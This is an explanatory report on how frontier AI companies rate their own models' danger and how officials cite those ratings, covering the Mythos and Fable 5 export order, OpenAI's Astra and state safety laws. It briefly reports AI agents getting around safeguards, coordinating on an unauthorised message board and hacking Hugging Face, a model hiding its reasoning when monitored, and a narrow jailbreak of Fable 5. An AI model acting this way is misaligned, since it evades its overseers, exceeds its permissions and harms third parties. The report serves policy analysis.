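# AI companies' own risk ratings as evidence in government policy: incentives, misclassification and safeguards

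## How AI developers rate the danger of their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. If the tests and the company's experts indicate that a model has such an ability, the company places it on a higher tier of a danger scale and adds protections. Each company wrote its own scale and its own staff decide where a model falls on it, so the rating is called a self-assessed risk tier, or self-rating. The company publishes the scale in a safety framework, a policy that defines the tiers and the safeguards each one requires. A particular model's rating usually appears in its system card, the developer's report on the model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards.

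Safety frameworks date from 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the research organisation that first proposed these frameworks, lists twelve developers that have published one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts of this kind remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

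Companies use the ratings mainly to decide what to train and release, and under what protections. Looking back on its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. Since 2026, officials and legislators have cited company ratings in arguments for security restrictions and binding rules. Once a rating has consequences like these, a developer has reasons unrelated to the model to rate its danger high or low.

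### From risk domain to required safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in some detail, and the other two companies follow a broadly similar one. A company first chooses which risk domains to track. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each domain must offer a plausible and measurable path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The choice of domains matters because a model cannot receive a tier in a domain that the company does not track. OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its criteria, whereas Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory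 level for harmful manipulation.

For each domain, the company works out how the harm could occur and writes a capability threshold, which describes the ability that would place a model in a higher tier. A model meets OpenAI's lower biological threshold if it gives a "novice" with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would offer.

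No test directly measures whether a model has reached a danger threshold, so OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies and sets in advance the scores that suggest it may have. OpenAI can also order more detailed "deep dives", which include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

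Developers base their ratings on judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes doubts about the tests themselves. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

The company then signs off on the results internally. OpenAI's staff send them to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-departmental group of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. The group also recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final determination. Google DeepMind refers only to "the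 appropriate governance function". Outsiders can comment but cannot overrule the company. Anthropic commits to external review of its periodic Risk Reports in certain cases, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Finally, the tier determines which safeguards the company's own policy requires. In most domains, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. It may adjust a tier's requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival.

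Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a dangerous level, so that the company has time to respond. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the dangerous level, and the company tested more often and brought protections forward, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Anyone who asked only whether the model had reached the dangerous level would have missed this warning.

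### The scales of three companies

Anthropic's current framework took effect in July 2026 and Google DeepMind's in April 2026. OpenAI's scale dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

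| Company and version | Levels | Domains | What a level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four described thresholds, with no numbered tiers for models | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A company plan for each threshold, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High; Critical | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: security controls and, in most domains, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
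| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Tracked Capability Level (significant harm); Critical Capability Level (severe harm) | Tracked: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); stealth and situational awareness. Critical: CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research | Tracked: an assessment of the risk left after safeguards. Critical: also a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

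Anthropic now uses the term "AI Safety Levels", such as ASL-3, only for groups of safeguards. Before October 2024 the term also covered models. "ASL-3" therefore describes the safeguards applied to a model and does not directly measure how dangerous the model is.

OpenAI's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability is the clearest example of how much room a threshold leaves for judgement. A model qualifies if it can, without human intervention, find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks through software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

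Applying this definition takes judgment. OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". It also doesn't say whether a person who sets up the test environment and picks the target counts as intervening, or whether a clever recombination of known techniques counts as novel. Two careful experts could both read the text correctly and still disagree about whether the same test results mean the model qualifies. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said in 2025 that the High cyber threshold "sounds pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". However, an exact number would risk the same problems that led Anthropic to drop its prespecified tests in 2024, when it said they could miss emerging risks or prove too conservative.

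### What a tier leaves out when someone quotes it alone

A tier usually describes what a model could do without protections. Residual risk, the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards, is assessed separately, so a model can be in a high tier and still have a residual risk low enough for release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the Critical cyber threshold and that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough to release it. The test results OpenAI presented there came from a configuration with special access for defensive security work, which ordinary users would not get. A legislator who learns only that a company is about to sell a "Critical" model therefore learns something about the model without safeguards but very little about the product being sold.

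Estimates of residual risk also depend on facts outside the model. Google DeepMind considers, among other things, how widely it will release the model and whether comparable models with weaker protections are already public. If they are, it rates the added risk of its own release lower. This is a sensible way to decide on a single release, but an "acceptable" residual risk may partly reflect the danger already posed by other companies' models.

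A rating can rest on either of two findings: that a model meets a threshold, or that the company cannot rule this out. In the second case, the developer may assign a higher tier because the evidence does not exclude the dangerous ability, which is called a precautionary classification. OpenAI made both findings about Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that the model met the threshold, and it had already tightened security and monitoring because of the August finding. Google DeepMind includes this kind of uncertainty in the definition of its level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when "we cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control.

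A cautious policy can put a model in a higher risk tier even when the model probably lacks the dangerous ability in question. Suppose a company thinks a model has a one-in-five chance of having the ability. The company can't rule the ability out, so it puts the model in the higher tier. If it did this with a hundred such models and its estimate was right, about eighty of them would lack the ability, even though the company had followed its policy correctly every time. This may be an excellent rule for deciding when to add safeguards, but anyone who took the tier to mean that a model has the ability would be wrong about four times in five.

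Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although those tests do not show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such a study ends. The company wrote that its own uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

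The qualifier is easily lost in news coverage. Axios headlined a December 2025 story *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. The OpenAI sentence quoted in the story is more guarded. OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level, and it was referring to capability rather than risk.

Ratings from different companies are hard to compare because the companies define the same terms differently. For OpenAI, Critical cyber capability means roughly that a model can attack hardened systems by itself. Google DeepMind's Critical level for cyber requires only that a model help attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore plausibly be Critical on Google DeepMind's scale but only High on OpenAI's. The companies also prescribe different responses to a Critical rating. OpenAI's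 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security and considers anything stricter probably not worth the harm to innovation.

The baselines differ too. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. For AI research, one of OpenAI's tests for a Critical rating is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the overall rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI, and Google DeepMind looks for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no figure. Anthropic's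 policy has no cyber threshold, so outsiders can't infer anything about a model's hacking ability from the lack of a cyber rating under it. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework with its own tiers, which it published to comply with a state law.

### Ratings above and below the evidence

Over-classification means rating a model as more dangerous than the evidence warrants, and under-classification means rating it as less dangerous. Either can result from strategy or honest error. Excessive caution can also cause over-classification, and neglect can cause under-classification. A precautionary classification is correct when a company reports that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability and its evidence supports exactly that claim. It is an over-classification if the evidence did rule the ability out, or if the company announces that the model meets the threshold when it knows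 only that the model might.

Both definitions compare the rating with the evidence, so a developer could keep its rating low by testing very little. A company that does so may have no evidence of danger, and its low rating will then match the evidence it has. This is called under-investigation, which means testing too little to learn that a higher rating is due. Checking a rating against the company's own test results will not detect it, so someone has to ask which tests the company should have run.

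Honest companies will produce plenty of wrong ratings, so a wrong rating need not be strategic. Some ratings will understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release even if the developer is trying hard to find them. Testing can also be sloppy. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes a 2024 disclosure that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had missed much. An outsider cannot tell from the disclosure whether haste, oversight or convenience explains the lapse.

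One mistaken high rating is weak evidence that a company inflates its ratings for gain. In the earlier illustration, 80% of the cautious company's high ratings are too high, even though it isn't acting strategically. For a company that inflates its ratings for gain, that share could be at most 100%. One mistaken high rating therefore multiplies the odds of strategy against caution by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. For someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, this raises the probability of strategy from 50% to at most about 56%.

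The illustration assumes that everyone knows the company's rule and that its estimate of one in five was honest. If the company announced a high rating as near-certain and it proved wrong, that would be stronger evidence against the company, as would a run of errors that all favoured it or internal documents that gave a different tier from the published one.

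## Documents: how officials and legislators have cited company ratings and warnings

Officials and legislators have cited both the formal tiers companies assign on their own risk scales and looser warnings, such as blog posts, chief executives' essays and disclosures after incidents, that describe a danger without placing the model on a scale. A company has to assign a tier by a written threshold, but it can word a warning however it likes. The best-known government documents of 2026 draw mostly on warnings.

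### Four degrees of reliance

The same company statement can carry very different weight in two government documents. A simple test is to strike the statement out and see what remains. There are four degrees of reliance:

1. Context. The author mentions the rating or warning as background. Without it, the argument stands as before.
2. Premise. The author argues from the statement to a conclusion. Without it, the argument loses a step, but nobody's legal duties change.
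3. Factual ground. An official with legal power issues an order and gives the statement as the fact that justifies it. Without it, the order loses its stated reason, and a court may strike it down.
4. Trigger. A law attaches a duty to the rating itself. The duty applies once the company assigns the tier, and no official has to judge whether the tier is right.

A developer can foresee the consequences of its rating much better at the fourth degree than at the first. When officials use a rating as context or as a premise, someone in government still has to decide whether to act. When a rating triggers a duty, the company determines whether that duty applies by setting the tier.

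### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company wrote that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It warned that if such abilities spread to less careful actors, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

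Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from" the requirements of its framework, which has no cyber threshold. In the domains the framework does cover, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. An official who read only the formal assessment would therefore have found it fairly reassuring, even though Anthropic would not release the model to the public.

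On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, as Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The timing suggests that the two officials were acting on what Anthropic had told the government privately, since press coverage had barely begun and the company had already discussed the model's abilities with US officials. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people for its account of the meeting. If they were right, officials called the meeting because of Mythos, and the warning was a basis for that decision.

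Three days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Hassett presented the company's decision about its own product as part of the government's response, but Anthropic had said it wanted first to develop safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs of models in this class.

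### How one claim changed on its way to a senator's letter

Anthropic's central claim in April was that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company linked the danger from this ability to a lack of safeguards.

The first press reports were fairly careful. Bloomberg attributed the claim to Anthropic and added that Mythos could find and exploit these flaws "when directed by a user to do so". It also noted that none of Anthropic's examples specifically involved financial institutions, although in one, a hostile website could read data from another site, such as a bank's. Later summaries were less precise. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had warned that the model's ability to find flaws made it "too risky to distribute more widely". This correctly describes the restriction but omits the plan to release such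 models once the safeguards were ready.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, took up the claim in a letter to Bessent on 3 June, which she alone signed (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She used The New York Times's description of Mythos as able to find and exploit hidden flaws in "the software that runs the world's banks, power grids and governments", and introduced it with "reportedly". She also wrote that the model's capabilities "reportedly" exceed those of human developers, but left out Anthropic's exception for the most skilled humans. In her eighth and last question, she dropped "reportedly" and asked what the Treasury had done, "given Mythos' capabilities of finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities" and the model's coming public release.

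Dropping "reportedly" from that last question did little harm, because Anthropic had stated without a hedge that Mythos finds and exploits zero-day flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model could do so autonomously when testers directed it to and gave it network access.

Two other problems with Warren's letter were more serious. First, it did not mention that the institute's test networks had no active defenders, or that the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, which is close to what a bank regulator would most want to know. Second, Warren correctly described a plan to sell "Mythos-class" models early in the letter, which Anthropic had said it would do only with new safeguards, but her last question referred to the release of Mythos itself. A reader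 would mistake what the model could do without safeguards for the residual risk of the public product.

Warren uses the warning as background for most of the eight questions in her letter. Those questions concern data breaches, staff cuts at the government's cybersecurity agency and a proposed rule that would limit what bank examiners can act on, and she could have asked them if Mythos had never existed. The third and eighth questions depend on the warning, because in them she asks what the Treasury did in response to the model.

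### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either one. As the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

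Bloomberg published the order, a letter from Lutnick, on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A Bloomberg story, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the letter's central sentence, which requires a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

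Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

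Neither provision mentions company ratings. The second requires a factual finding that the risk of diversion is unacceptable, and a company's own warning could serve as evidence for it. News reports of the letter seem to disagree about whether Lutnick gave any evidence. A Reuters story published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he noted the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, because he could have stated the conclusion the regulation requires without stating the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review found that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

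So Lutnick cited neither a tier nor a warning as the factual basis for the order. A warning may still have helped him. Mayer Brown thought the finding of unacceptable risk had "a factual basis in public record", given the models' reported offensive capabilities, and much of that record was Anthropic's own announcements. If a court had asked Commerce to defend its finding, government lawyers could have quoted *Project Glasswing*.

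Officials said the order was a response to a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the order, an administration official said Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic later identified the source as Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

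Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, gave a somewhat different account to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and he said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Perhaps the evaluation concerned what the model could do if the safeguards failed. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from the evaluation.

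The government may have had its own evidence about that. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, an online commentary, quotes a social-media post about a report in The Economist. According to the post, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during a test. The story came out on 11 June, the day before the order. The commentary cautions against making too much of this indirect account. If it is even roughly right, though, officials did not need Anthropic's warnings to know that the model was dangerous.

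Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the missing reasons. In the letter, posted by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), they asked what facts and technical evaluations the finding was based on and whether Commerce had tested every comparable model against the same standard.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, might have produced answers. Legion, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's summary of the complaint in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

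The argument had some force, because Commerce had advised industry since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Mayer Brown called the order's position on this point novel. But Legion dropped its suit after the controls ended, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case did not settle whether the order was lawful or whether the government had enough evidence for it.

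Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) he said talks with the company had produced "significant progress". On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing models, and report malicious activity.

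Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion, points out that he set no criteria for doing so. The settlement does not refer to a tier. It calls for Anthropic to look for problems and report more of them, just after the company had learned how much harm a single report could do to it.

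### Did Anthropic ask for this?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to lead White House policy on AI, published the administration's account on 13 June. According to the summary of his post in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails between Fable and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks found the refusal inconsistent with Anthropic's own lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

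This argument uses the company's warning as a premise. A flaw in a safeguard is only as serious as what the safeguard blocks, and Anthropic had spent two months telling people how serious that was. Sacks could reason that if the April warning was true, a way around Fable's filters was serious by Anthropic's own account.

Sacks had a point about what Anthropic wanted. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that, two days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat to national security and asking for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Amodei's view that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks. But Amodei wanted officials to use that power in light of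 a third party's assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions, and Lutnick's letter offered neither. The word "cyberweapon" is also stronger than the language in either passage.

Anthropic accepted that Mythos was dangerous but denied that the jailbreak had unlocked its dangerous capabilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could show the same level of ability. In further tests by the end of June, Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

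Anthropic's comparison is a good answer to the narrow question of whether the jailbreak unlocked what made Mythos unusual. If Haiku 4.5 can do what the jailbroken Fable did, the jailbreak did not unlock it. Anthropic ran the comparison while its best products were offline, so it had a strong incentive to find this result. However, more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and specialists also supported Anthropic's side, signing a letter that asked the government to lift the restrictions.

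Sacks's broader worry still stands after the reply, because Anthropic wrote in the same statement that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. When that happens, an attacker will be able to get the abilities described in the April warning.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. The administration official who spoke to Axios said the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

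Some outside critics thought Anthropic's warnings had led to the order. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, wrote that the company had invited far-reaching controls, though he also criticised the order as a politicised escalation. Their explanation is plausible, but neither man offers evidence about how Commerce made its decision in the remarks that Just Security quotes.

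### September: a formal tier and a set of admissions

OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for Astra gave legislators a formal tier to cite. In September, the lawmakers behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on a slower pace of development and let outsiders verify it. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described Astra as OpenAI's "first model to reach the company's 'critical' cybersecurity capability threshold". This wording is accurate and makes clear that the threshold is OpenAI's own and concerns capability. The press release does not mention OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

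The lawmakers based their case for a pact on an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They called this behaviour "a warning shot". The sentence about the Critical threshold is only context, and their argument would be just as strong without it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal made more use of OpenAI's disclosures. He began a letter of 9 September to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with its admission in July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He then cited its disclosure that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. He used these disclosures to argue for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing",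 which a bill of his would require. He did not mention that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical.

He accepted what OpenAI had admitted against its own interest but questioned what it might have left out. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI had given two outside auditors, METR and Redwood, data on only one week of the incident. Those reports arguably support compulsory audits better than the admissions do, because they suggest that a company's voluntary account can be incomplete.

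Blumenthal's claims, like Warren's, became stronger over the course of his letter. Near the beginning, he wrote that Astra had shown "signs" of concealment. By the fifth question, he was writing that OpenAI "has acknowledged" that the model is "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring". His footnote for the original disclosure links to a post on X, which gives less detail than a system card.

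A developer deciding how frankly to describe a danger would also care about who bears the cost when an official uses its words. That varied a good deal:

| Document or event | Company statement cited | Degree of reliance | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury meeting, 7 April | Warning about Mythos | Premise | Banks |
| Warren's letter, 3 June | Warning about Mythos, largely through the press | Premise in two questions, context elsewhere | Banks, their suppliers and regulators |
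| Lutnick's order, 12 June | None | None stated | Anthropic and its customers |
| State lawmakers' call, September | OpenAI's Critical tier | Context | Leading developers, if they agreed to a pact |
| Blumenthal's letter, 9 September | OpenAI's disclosures about its agents and Astra | Premise | AI developers, through compulsory audits |

The only binding act among the five cites no company statement, and the other four use such statements at most as a premise. On the published evidence, company warnings have shaped the arguments for restrictions and mandates, but no official in these five cases has based a legal order on a company's risk rating.

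### A security designation without a rating

The government can also restrict an AI company for reasons unrelated to any model's danger level. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and confirmed this security designation in letters dated 3 March. No American company had received one before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, so a lower risk rating would not have helped Anthropic.

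The Pentagon made two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. A federal court in California blocked one on 26 March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's (2026) filing in the other case. That case is before an appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the challenge, though it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

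The judges sounded doubtful about Anthropic's position at the May hearing, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026) reports that in early June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation and both sides told the court it should still decide the case. At that point, one designation was blocked and the other remained in force.

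This quarrel makes the export-control order harder to interpret. Lutnick's letter arrived three months into it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied that the quarrel and the order were connected. Some evidence supports him. Later in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, at the government's request and under the voluntary approach of Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's frank warnings, its feud with the Pentagon and the jailbreak report could each have contributed to the order, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

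## Legal texts: which rules attach duties to a company's own rating

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to keep the promises in their own safety frameworks. Many of those promises depend on a model's risk tier, so a company's own rating can create a legal duty. Other rules take part of the decision about a model's rating away from the company. The European Union looks first at how much computing power a developer used to train the model, and a presidential order of June 2026 leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

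### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. It places its main duties on any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

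The framework has to describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, how it tests models against them and what protections it applies as a result. Legislators set no thresholds themselves, and they made tiers optional by writing that a framework "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

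Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold for the main duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

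New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds these two laws and California's very similar in scope and substance, and all three require developers to implement, comply with and publish a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model in which Illinois follows the definitions and thresholds of California's law and New York's amended act. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced maximum penalties under the act of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

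Illinois set the same maximum penalties, and only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start later, according to Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins date the audit requirement to January 2028. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so avoiding all three would be costly for a developer.

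Illinois's main addition is an outside audit, which law firms describe differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that each developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. DLA Piper describes the requirement as an audit of AI models. A compliance auditor could discover that a company skipped a promised test or released a model rated High without the promised safeguards. But the auditor might not check whether the promised testing was enough, and so could pass a company whose low rating came from too little investigation. The compliance reading fits the rest of the law better, because the state provides no danger scale of its own for an auditor to apply.

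### How a voluntary tier becomes a legal duty

Suppose a company's framework says it will apply a certain safeguard to every model it rates High. This promise is voluntary until a state law requires the company to comply with its framework. After that, if the company rates a new model High, it has a legal duty to apply the safeguard before releasing the model.

The rating is a trigger in the sense used earlier. Unusually, the company wrote both the duty and the scale, so it can limit its legal exposure by rating the model lower or by promising less.

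Promising less is probably the safer option for a company. For example, two companies might both plan to give outside experts 200 hours with each model they rate High. The first puts that number in its framework, while the second promises only "appropriate external testing". Both then rush a release and allow only 150 hours. The first company has broken the law, but the second almost certainly hasn't, even though both allowed the same amount of testing. The first company's lawyers will presumably recommend the vaguer wording for its next framework.

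SB 53 lets a company revise its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The company doesn't need approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

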